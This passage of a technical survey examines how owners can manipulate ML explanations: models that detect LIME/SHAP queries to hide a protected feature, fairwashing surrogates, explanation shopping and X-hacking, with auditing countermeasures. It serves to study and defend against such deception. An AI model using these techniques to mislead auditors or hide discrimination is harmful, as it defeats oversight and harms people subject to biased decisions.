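LIME's altered texts and images also look unusual. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's altered copies of a text could plausibly come from the same distribution as similar real texts. The test rejected this for all 717 newsgroup posts when it used 20 or more real texts for comparison, and for 417 of them when it used only two. They also compared altered copies of 188 ImageNet pictures with random pictures of the same class, and the test rejected a shared distribution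 every time.

With 20 texts for comparison, the classifier's outputs on the copies also had a detectably different distribution from its outputs on the real texts for 515 of the 717 posts. With 100 texts, this was true for 716 posts. The counts depend partly on sample size, because a test with more data can detect smaller differences. They show that the artificial inputs are unusual as a group, but not that any particular one is impossible.

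### Queries that break the rules of the data

Some artificial inputs could never occur as real cases. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that detect attacks in network traffic, where the features obey strict rules. A connection can't have a negative duration, its average packet can't be longer than its longest one, and it can't have flags that belong to a protocol it doesn't use. Random noise or a mixture of two records can easily break these rules.

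One experiment compared standard LIME with a version that repairs the altered copies of each input so that they obey the rules, using three types of model on four datasets. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME gave the same top features every time it explained the same input, an overlap score of 1. The repaired version's overlap score averaged 0.575 in those six. In five of the twelve, the repair changed the sign of a faithfulness measure, the association between LIME's scores and the measured effect of replacing features.

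These differences are large, but they can't all be attributed to impossible inputs, because the new version also drew its samples differently. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave it to future work to count how often standard explainers break the rules. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how standard LIME and Kernel SHAP ignore dependencies between features.

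El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that an explainer confined to permitted inputs gives the same attribution for any two models that agree on all of those inputs. If the explainer uses the same random numbers for both models, its first query is the same, so the models return the same output. Each later query can depend only on earlier outputs, so it is the same too. A model's behaviour on impossible inputs therefore can't affect the attribution.

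The theorem offers limited protection, because an input can obey every declared rule and still look nothing like a real case. For example, a 19-year-old loan applicant cannot have spent thirty years in a job, but one with a surgeon's salary breaks no rule of arithmetic. A detector could still flag the application with the high salary, and the model could treat it differently from a typical one. Preventing this would require the explainer to use inputs that are hard to tell from real cases, which defences based on realistic sampling aim to produce.

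### Misleading scores without a dishonest owner

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that even a model that wasn't built to deceive and is right about all real data can get highly misleading Shapley values if it is wrong on inputs unlike that data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels as dogs. If SHAP replaces absent pixels with black ones, its explanation for a real picture of a dog may largely reflect this tendency.

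Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such errors occur, using data for which they knew the right explanation. They generated records with 20 features and trained a standard model to find outliers. In a normal record, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In an outlier, the first five features were close to one of these values and the remaining fifteen were close to the other. The model classified every record correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features.

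Shapley values computed from spliced records failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The splicing caused the errors, because joining part of a record near 0 to part of a record near 1 creates the kind of mismatch that the model detects, even if both records are normal. When Frye and colleagues filled in the absent features with values that fitted the present ones, the error rate was far lower.

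An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it, so an auditor can't infer dishonesty from a single wrong attribution. But there is no particular reason for accidental errors to favour the model's owner. In Slack's experiments, attribution shifted from a protected feature to a harmless one in case after case, which requires deliberate design. An auditor who could read the model's code would also find the detector that recognises LIME and SHAP's synthetic inputs and the second rule that answers them.

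### Other settings and other explainers

Changing LIME's and SHAP's ordinary settings did little to weaken the disguise on COMPAS. Slack and colleagues varied the width of the neighbourhood from which LIME draws most of its evidence, from about a fifth of the default to a quarter above it, and also changed LIME's distance measure. The disguise worked equally well with these changes, and also when SHAP summarised the reference data by 5 or 15 typical points instead of the 10 for which they had built the models. It worked even better against SHAP when the reference was all zeros.

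Switching to another explainer was more effective. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and models built to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A model's owner therefore has to anticipate the auditor's method or find a weakness that several methods share. The method can matter a lot even when the disguise targets it directly, as with IME, where failure rates ranged from 6 per cent on COMPAS to 93 per cent on Communities and Crime.

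Explainers that examine the model's structure can avoid much of the problem. Biradar and colleagues computed every minimal set of features whose values guarantee a model's output, whatever the other features are. They scored each feature by how many of these sets it belonged to, or by how small those sets were. Three versions of this score ranked race first for 84 to 95 per cent of COMPAS defendants. The exceptions were defendants whom the detector had mistaken for artificial inputs, so race had not decided their cases.

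One of the three versions also ranked each decoy joint first in about 60 per cent of cases, so it did not always separate race from the features that hid it. These methods need access to the model itself, so an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't use them. For most common types of model, the computation is also intractable in general.

A protected feature can also get a SHAP score of zero without any detector if the model infers it from other columns, as Heo's income model may have done. Frye and colleagues retrained a census income model with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new model matched the old one's predictions on 98.5 per cent of the data, but the standard SHAP score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. Shapley values computed from realistic inputs were similar for both models, because these values credit a feature for the information it carries,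 even if the model gets that information from another column. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026), which studied tampering with a model's outputs, also concludes that the lack of a strong SHAP signal for a protected feature is not evidence of fairness.

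## Fairwashing with a simple model that looks fairer than the real one

An owner who wants to hide discrimination can also leave the model untouched and give the auditor a surrogate, a simple model offered as an explanation of the complex one. Honest owners use surrogates too, fitting a short list of rules or a small decision tree to the complex model's decisions on a set of cases. The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the complex model. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity disagrees with the complex model on 5 per cent of cases, and a dishonest owner can influence which ones.

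Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value, such as fairness. Their technique, which they call rationalisation, finds an interpretable surrogate that approximates the real model but is fairer. They mostly measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In their main scenario, a group of people complain about unfair decisions, and the company offers one surrogate to explain all their cases.

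### What a fairer surrogate costs in fidelity

Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The owner presents a surrogate that refuses five of the men the model approved and approves five of the women it refused. The surrogate approves 55 men and 45 women, which halves the gap to 10 points. It differs from the model on only 10 of 200 cases, so its fidelity is 95 per cent.

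Let *d_m* and *d_w* be the shares of men and women for whom the surrogate and the model disagree. Changing one man's decision moves the men's approval rate by one man's share of the group, so all the changes together can move it by at most *d_m*. The same holds for women, so the gap can shrink by at most *d_m* + *d_w*. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate of disagreement is the average of the two shares, and closing the gap by Δ costs at least Δ/2 of fidelity:

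$$1-\text{fidelity}=\frac{d_m+d_w}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The example reaches this minimum because every change narrows the gap. Removing the gap would take 20 changes and leave fidelity at 90 per cent.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a closely related inequality. If two groups have different rates of some outcome, a predictor with no demographic parity gap must have error rates in the two groups that add up to at least that difference. The same argument proves the rule for surrogates if the real model's decisions replace the true outcomes.

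Zhao and Gordon also point out that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large. Fairwashing therefore requires less disagreement with the model when the groups differ in size. If the bank has 180 male and 20 female applicants and approves 108 men and 8 women, the rates are again 60 and 40 per cent. A surrogate that approves four more women removes the gap and still agrees with the model on 98 per cent of cases. In general, the minimum disagreement rate is Δ times the smaller group's share of the cases.

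An auditor can use the rule in reverse. If a surrogate has a gap of 10 points and a fidelity of 95 per cent, and the groups are equally large, the real gap could be as high as 20 points. If women are only a tenth of the applicants, the 5 per cent of cases where the surrogate and the real model disagree could include half of the women, and the real gap could be as high as 60 points. A single fidelity figure is therefore weak evidence of how the real model treats a small group.

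### Searching for a convenient list of rules

A real surrogate can't choose individual cases to change, because it has to follow a few simple rules. LaundryML, the program that Aïvodji and colleagues wrote, searches for rule lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. It looks for lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

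Disagreement is one minus fidelity, unfairness is the surrogate's demographic parity gap, and *K* is the number of rules. The parameter λ penalises long lists, which are hard to read. With β = 0, the program searches for a short, faithful approximation, and a higher β gives more weight to making the surrogate look fair.

In the example of 100 men and 100 women, if both surrogates have the same number of rules, a perfect copy of the model scores 0.20β and the fairer-looking surrogate scores 0.05(1 − β) + 0.10β. Lower scores are better, so the fairer-looking surrogate has the better score only when β is above one third.

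The program produces many good rule lists, so the owner can pick the most convenient. Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ. They kept the lists whose gap was at most half the real model's and chose the one with the highest fidelity. The real models were random forests, large collections of decision trees whose votes determine the answer.

| Data | Groups compared | Real model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
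|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | Women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The Adult surrogate is a plausible explanation, but the COMPAS surrogate disagrees with the forest on a quarter of the defendants, which should make any auditor suspicious. Most of that disagreement probably comes from approximating a forest with a short list of rules. If a surrogate could change the prediction for any individual case, closing the gap by the same amount would require losing at most 3.6 points of fidelity on Adult and 4.5 on COMPAS. The actual losses were 9.2 points on Adult and 25.2 on COMPAS.

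Aïvodji and colleagues also ran FairML on the real models and the surrogates. FairML is an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. On Adult, gender ranked second in the real model and last in the surrogate. On COMPAS, race ranked fifth in the real model and thirteenth in the surrogate. The rankings were accurate for the surrogates, which did rely less on gender and race. An auditor would have to run FairML on the real model to learn about its decisions.

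The program can also explain one unfavourable decision at a time. For each of 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, it searched for a rule list that gave the same decision as the real model and was as fair as possible among similar people. With β = 0.9, it found a list with no gap for each woman, and a list with at most half the real model's gap for each defendant. This test is easier than it sounds, because the list only has to match the model's decision for one person. A rule that refuses all of these similar people would pass with no gap.

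### New people and new models

A surrogate fitted to one group of complainants might fail when the auditor tries it on other people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). For each dataset, they trained a neural network and three models that combine many simple classifiers (AdaBoost, random forests and XGBoost). They then fitted surrogates under 300 different limits on unfairness and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

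The table shows the demographic parity gaps of the real models. It also shows the lowest fidelity of logistic regression surrogates (weighted sums of the features with a cut-off) that were at most half as unfair as the real models. The fidelity figures hold for all four definitions of unfairness in the study.

| Data | Groups compared | Real models' gaps | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% |
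| Marketing (a Portuguese bank's customers) | Aged 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwanese card users) | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% |

The four results are not equally impressive, because halving a 3-point gap on Default Credit requires giving up less than one point of fidelity, whereas halving a 28-point gap on COMPAS can require giving up as many as seven. Fidelity also depends on how one-sided the decisions are. If a model rejects 90 per cent of people, a surrogate that rejects everyone has 90 per cent fidelity and no gap. It is more informative to compare against surrogates of the same type built without the fairness limit, and Aïvodji and colleagues found that adding the limit reduced fidelity only slightly.

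The surrogates' fidelity and unfairness stayed about the same when tested on people not used to fit them. An auditor who tested them on a second group of complainants would catch only the few whose fidelity dropped sharply. However, the original groups were large, from about 1,000 people for COMPAS to 8,000 for Adult, and the researchers drew both groups at random from the same data, so a surrogate fitted to 30 real complainants could still easily fail on the next 30.

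Companies also update their models, and an old surrogate might not match the new version. To imitate an update, Aïvodji and colleagues fitted a surrogate to one type of model and compared it with the other three. On Adult, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity to the neural network had fidelities of 94, 95 and 93 per cent to the AdaBoost, random forest and XGBoost models. That surrogate had to keep the difference between men's and women's false positive rates to 0.05. (A false positive here is someone with a low income whom the model puts in the high-income group.)

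Transfer did not work for every combination, but it is not surprising that it often did. If two models agree on 95 per cent of cases, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity to one must have at least 90 per cent fidelity to the other. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that neither high nor stable fidelity is good evidence that a surrogate was not built to fairwash the model.

### Whether misleading surrogates raise trust

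Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations work on people with relevant knowledge. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted.

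They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
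| A surrogate with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance, but the difference between these two groups and the other two is much too large for that. The students' written reasons also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. The students trusted the misleading surrogates even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

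Unlike LaundryML's surrogates, these misled people mainly by hiding the reasons for the model's unfair decisions. At a fidelity of 98.2 per cent, a surrogate makes nearly the same decisions as the model and can hide at most 3.6 points of a gap between two equally large groups. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can hide the reasons even with perfect fidelity. A redundant feature is enough, as with income and taxes in the bank's data. If postcode matched race exactly, a surrogate could use postcode instead. Its rules would look innocent, but counting its decisions by race would reveal the same gap as in the real model.

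Six other students could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but asking directly about race is a sensible way to look for a bias that the owner's chosen explanation may leave out.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023), a larger study with 350 participants, found that even honest explanations can fail to reveal a bias. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that was biased against women. When the model used gender directly, explanations showing how much each feature contributed helped participants notice the unfairness. When it instead used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college, the explanations made no significant difference to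 how fair participants thought the model was.

In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the model's predictions. In the university case, combining explanations with a disclosure that the model was biased helped people recognise the unfairness and accept more women. An auditor should therefore ask for the model's approval rates by group alongside any explanation.

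### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

One way to assess the risk of fairwashing is to measure how much unfairness varies among the surrogates the owner could have chosen. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method for computing the range of unfairness among models that perform about equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues applied it to surrogates by searching for the least unfair one at fidelity levels from 70 to 98 per cent. For logistic regression surrogates of a neural network, the range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult.

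A wide range shows only that the owner could have cheated. But if surrogates with 95 per cent fidelity have gaps from 2 to 20 points and the owner presents one with a gap of 2, an auditor has good reason to ask how the owner chose it. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied sets of equally accurate predictive models and concluded that people who want a fair one need to look for it deliberately. If the same is true of surrogates, an owner is unlikely to find an unusually fair one by chance.

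Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look instead at where the surrogate makes its errors. Their auditor has the decisions that the complainants received and can query the surrogate about the same people. For each group, let *T* be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate repeats, and *F* the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. If the model approves a share *p* of a group, the surrogate approves *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. When *T* and *F* are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

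$$\text{surrogate's gap}=(T-F)\times\text{model's gap}$$

Even a surrogate built in good faith therefore understates the gap unless it copies the model perfectly. With *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05, the 20-point gap in the earlier example becomes 18 points. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the real model is unfair, although fairwashing that comes from ordinary errors need not be deliberate.

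Deliberate fairwashing makes the errors differ between the groups. The table compares this honest surrogate with the dishonest one from the earlier example. Each differs from the model on 10 of 200 cases.

| Surrogate's errors | Honest | Fairwashed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved men whom it refuses | 3 | 5 |
| Refused men whom it approves | 2 | 0 |
| Approved women whom it refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Refused women whom it approves | 3 | 5 |
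| Gap between men and women | 18 points | 10 points |

Both surrogates have 95 per cent fidelity, overall and within each group. Only the direction of their errors distinguishes them. When the fairwashed surrogate disagrees with the real model, it always predicts a worse outcome for men and a better one for women. The detector, FRAUD-Detect, computes the error rates in both directions for each group and combines the differences into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It reports fairwashing if this number exceeds a threshold.

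How well the detector works depends on the data. For decision-tree surrogates of AdaBoost models on COMPAS, the average divergence rose from 0.105 at what Shamsabadi and colleagues call 5 per cent fairwashing to 0.206 at 50 per cent. On the Marketing data, the averages at those two levels were 0.035 and 0.034, so the detector could not distinguish mild from severe cases.

The threshold is also hard to choose. One AdaBoost model on COMPAS had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, an owner who knew about the test could still present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that escaped detection was 10.7 points, which is half of the real one. But logistic regression surrogates with only 5 per cent fairwashing had an average divergence of about 0.10 on the same data, so the stricter threshold would probably flag around half of them. Shamsabadi and colleagues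 describe their detector as robust against an informed owner, which seems too strong for these numbers. They also analyse only yes-or-no decisions and demographic parity.

An auditor who can count the real approvals by group can find the gap without a detector. The detector adds evidence about whether the owner tampered with the explanation. Complainants may not be typical of everyone subject to the model's decisions, so the auditor would ideally count decisions for a representative sample. If the owner supplies the answers, the auditor could check them against an independent second source, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes.

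Another option is to take the choice of surrogate away from the owner. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that when a provider explains what change would have reversed a decision, auditors can rarely tell afterwards whether it picked a convenient explanation. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead. For surrogates, this could mean that the regulator prescribes the model's type and maximum size, and the auditor fits it. Even this may not be enough, since Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) show in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* that a surrogate decision tree can fail to show blatant discrimination near its top.

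Owners often refuse access to the real model because it is a trade secret. With zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, an owner can prove a fairness claim about the model without revealing anything else about it. The system in *FairProof* (2024) gives each customer a proof that a fairness certificate for their case is correct and that the owner uses the same model for everyone. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes proofs about gaps between groups, measured on a dataset that the owner commits to in advance, so the result is only as reliable as that dataset. *FairZK* (2025) doesn't need a specific dataset because it derives limits on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. Producing a proof this way took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. These proofs can replace a surrogate as evidence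 of fairness, but they don't show why the model refused a particular applicant.

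## Choosing a convenient explanation among defensible ones

A bank can mislead an auditor by computing several accepted explanations of the same decision and reporting the one that suits it best. This practice, known as explanation shopping, doesn't require the bank to build a surrogate, retrain its model or alter an input. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that an explanation picked this way is still technically correct. Even an employee who writes the refusal letters but has no power to change the model can shop for explanations.

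The bank chooses the attribution method, the method's settings, the reference data, and which of several equally accurate models to deploy. The first three choices don't change the model. Choosing a different model changes some of the decisions, but nobody can object that it is less accurate than the others.

### One score, three correct attributions

Suppose a lender calculates risk by multiplying the number of missed payments by the size of the loan in tens of thousands of dollars, so that *f* = *x₁x₂*. An applicant who has missed 2 payments and wants a loan of 3 gets a score of 6. If SHAP compares this applicant with a single reference person whose values are (*a*, *b*), the Shapley formula becomes

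$$\phi_1=\frac{(x_1-a)(x_2+b)}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{(x_2-b)(x_1+a)}{2}$$

Each score averages the changes in the output when that feature switches to the applicant's value first and when it switches second.

| Reference person | Values | Missed payments | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, no loan | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Same record as the applicant, no loan | (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Clean record, same loan as the applicant | (0, 3) | 6 | 0 |

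All three attributions are correct for their reference. For example, the missed payments account for the whole difference between this applicant and someone with a clean record who wants the same loan. All three also add up to 6, so checking the total doesn't help anyone choose between them. The lender can therefore name either feature as the main reason for a refusal and support it with an exact calculation.

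When the reference is a sample of people, SHAP averages the scores over the sample. If half the sample has the values (2, 0) and half has (0, 3), both features score 3. If four-fifths have (0, 3), missed payments scores 4.8 and loan size scores 1.2. Whoever chooses the make-up of the sample therefore determines how the total is split between the two features.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers have applied the Shapley rule to models in many ways that give very different results. They therefore think little is settled by the theorem people often cite to defend Shapley values, which shows that only one way of dividing a total satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

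Setting income to zero describes a very poor applicant rather than removing income from the input. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) states that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which integrated gradients could give most features attributions of opposite sign depending on whether the baseline was zero or the mean.

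### Changing the method or its settings

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) tested how much freedom these choices give an owner. They trained a collection of decision trees on the Adult census data and explained its prediction for one person in four ways, using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and a method based on DiCE, a program that searches for changes to the input that would reverse the decision. One version of SHAP gave a high score to the person's age, while the DiCE-based method ranked capital gains first.

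Bordt and colleagues present such cases for individual people but don't calculate how often the methods disagree. For some people, LIME and SHAP gave very similar attributions. A study that Sarpong and Commey cite gives a better idea of how common disagreement is. It compared six methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

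Methods can even disagree about whether a feature counts for or against the outcome. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) explained a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. According to LIME and integrated gradients, the patient's body mass index pushed the prediction towards diabetes, but according to SHAP it pushed the prediction away. The gradient map gave the highest score to a measure of family history.

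Bordt and colleagues accept the objection that these methods measure different things and should not be expected to agree. They say this is their point, because the owner can choose what to measure.

Choosing the settings of a single method gives almost as much freedom as choosing the method. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Shapley values computed from a fixed baseline gave the other seven features a score of zero. The conditional version, which uses only realistic combinations of values, gave them nonzero scores. If a bank's model infers sex from other features, only the conditional version is likely to show it, so the bank and a rejected applicant would prefer different versions.

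Explanations that tell an applicant what to change offer even more choice. Bordt and colleagues could generate more than 100 different such explanations for each individual in the German Credit data. Goethals and colleagues describe a refused applicant in an Australian dataset for whom one program changed only the entry for having a bank account, and another only the entry for other investments. By switching programs, a provider could bring any feature into this applicant's explanation. Some programs, including DiCE, also let the user list which features may appear, so leaving gender off the list keeps it out of every explanation.

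### Who draws the reference sample

*RelShap* (2026) states that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the data follow the same distribution as the training data. This is reasonable for large samples, but people often use about 100 records to save time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested samples of that size in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They drew five reference samples from the training data and compared the results for the same model and applicant.

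For one refused applicant in the German Credit data, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length in the first run, but savings, checking account and credit history in the second. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset of borrowers, the top feature in a neural network's explanations differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs of runs. More careful sampling reduced this to 32.0 per cent.

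The problem was much smaller on German Credit. With the same type of network, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 per cent of runs, so the applicant with two completely different lists is not typical. The scores themselves also changed very little, even on the larger dataset. The features probably changed order because several had almost equal scores.

A bank could exploit this by rerunning SHAP until it got an explanation it liked. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases from the larger dataset, or roughly ten seconds per case, so a bank could quickly redo the explanation in an inconvenient letter.

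A company can change an explanation more by choosing the reference sample deliberately than by redrawing it at random until the result is convenient. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) found that a company choosing the sample this way can reduce a protected feature's score by up to 90 per cent and still pass the statistical tests they considered.

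An auditor who reruns SHAP on the company's sample will get the same scores, so reproducing the result does not guard against a conveniently chosen sample. The auditor should draw the sample instead. The company first commits to a numbered list of all its records, so that it cannot add or remove any later. The auditor then picks numbers at random, and the company must supply exactly those records. If privacy rules prevent the records from leaving the company, the auditor can run the calculation there.

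This keeps the company from influencing which records enter the sample, but the list itself could still be incomplete or altered. The auditor can check some entries against documents the company doesn't control, such as the letters applicants received. A sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, so the auditor should use a large sample or several small ones.

Even with random sampling, someone must also choose which group to sample. In the lender example, comparing the applicant with a random sample of people who have clean records and loans of any size will always give the applicant's missed payments a higher score than the loan. An auditor who wants to know whether women do worse than men needs men in the reference group.

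### Searching for a model with the right explanation

Bordt and colleagues also compared a linear regression and a random forest on a set of diabetes records. The models had accuracies of 71 and 74 per cent and agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but even when they agreed about a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ considerably. In another test, on breast cancer data, one classifier was trained on the true labels and an identical one on random labels. The first reached an accuracy of 96 per cent and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A reader therefore can't judge a model by whether its explanations look sensible.

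*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily someone could find a model with a particular explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and publish only those with significant results. Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets and noted the feature with the highest average SHAP score. They then used a program to build and compare models for one hour per dataset, looking for any that were more accurate than the forest but did not have that feature among their top three.

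They found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every model that beat the forest had different top features. In heart disease data, several of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could publish one of them as evidence that height protects against heart disease, without mentioning that other models showed the opposite or no effect.

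A second program looked for models with both high accuracy and a low score for the unwanted feature. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets. It needed less than six minutes for 14 of them, including just over two for a set of credit applications, and 55 minutes for German Credit. Sharma and colleagues also ran 12-hour searches for the four highest-ranked features in each dataset, 92 features in total. For 20 of these, the searches found no sufficiently accurate model. The researchers interpret this as resistance to X-hacking, though it may only mean that the original forest was hard to beat.

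These figures measure how much choice there is among explanations, not how often the chosen one would be wrong. A random forest with default settings is a modest standard, and a more accurate model with different top features may reflect the data better. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used the technique in practice.

They attribute the differences between datasets to redundant features, such as income and taxes in the bank's data. They conclude that if all the features are independent, nobody can change the scores without changing the accuracy.

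That is plausible for models close to the best possible accuracy, but it isn't true in general. Suppose the right answer is the majority result of three independent coin tosses. A model that looks only at the first toss is right 75 per cent of the time, as is one that looks only at the second, but the two models have completely different attributions. An owner who only has to match a mediocre baseline can likewise choose between models with different attributions.

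### When a choice becomes a deception

Someone has to choose a method, its settings and a baseline, so choosing is not dishonest in itself. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on a baseline as a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one correct answer. This standard is too lenient for an owner with something to hide. A bank can meet the standard by naming the baseline it used, even if it tried nineteen others and didn't tell the reader. Sharma and colleagues call the equivalent search among models "lying through omission".

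The more methods a bank can try, the less a reader can infer from the explanation it chooses. Suppose a model relies heavily on gender, and any one method has a 30 per cent chance of leaving gender out of the top two features. If the bank can try four methods whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one leaves gender out rises to 76 per cent. Real methods share some of their errors, so the increase would be smaller, but the absence of gender from the chosen explanation is still much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

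Choosing among defensible explanations can harm people even when the model is fair. Goethals and colleagues describe a lender that gives its preferred applicants advice they can easily follow, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to double their income. All of the advice might be correct, and an audit of the model would find no problem. Other providers might choose explanations for profit, for example by telling job applicants that they lack a skill and showing them an advertisement for a course.

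Having many explanations is useful when everyone wants the same thing. A developer looking for errors in a model can learn from each method and has no reason to hide any results. Goethals and colleagues also mention providers who might avoid certain explanations so they don't reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that unregulated companies should make that decision.

Choosing between models is harder to judge, because the explanation describes the model the bank uses. If the bank looks for an accurate model that relies less on gender and deploys it, its customers may be better off. An auditor can check whether the gap between men's and women's approval rates has fallen along with gender's attribution score. The danger is greater in science, because readers take the explanation as evidence about the world. The claim about height and heart disease would be misleading even if the attribution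 described its model perfectly.

### Limiting the choice

The simplest remedy is to commit to a method before anyone sees the results. Goethals and colleagues want regulators to first require full disclosure of the method and settings, and later require standards for which method to use in which situation. The method's name alone is not enough detail, because "SHAP" covers many different calculations. Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist also includes the exact output being explained, the reference data, the number of samples, the random seeds and how the scores are displayed. If the same specification applies to every applicant, the bank can no longer choose a convenient explanation for each case or give some groups worse advice than others.

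A bank that writes its own specification can still test the options on past applicants and commit to the most convenient one, so a regulator should make the choice. Publishing the method also has a drawback, because the models that Slack and colleagues built to disguise discrimination worked best against the explainer they were designed to fool. A public standard therefore suits letters to applicants, but an auditor should be free to use other methods without announcing them.

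A fixed procedure can also give consistent but unrepresentative results. Summarising the reference data by a few typical points makes repeated runs agree much more closely. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared the resulting top-three lists with lists computed from all the training data. The difference exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

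Reporting the full range of results avoids having to choose one, but the range can be too wide to be useful. In the lender's example, each feature's score runs from 0 to 6, so the applicant can't use the scores to decide what to do. Reporting a range works better for one source of variation at a time. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP repeatedly and reporting how much the ranking changes. The lender could then state in a refusal letter that two reasons were about equally important, instead of putting one first by chance.

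To check whether an analyst chose a model for its convenient explanation, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer train many plausible models on the same data and plot the scores they give to the disputed feature. If the published score is at the extreme end of the plot, the analyst may have chosen the model to get that score. An honest analyst could also get an extreme score by luck, and the plot depends on which models the reviewer considers plausible. Registering analysis plans in advance would help, provided they cover all the models and settings the analyst might try.

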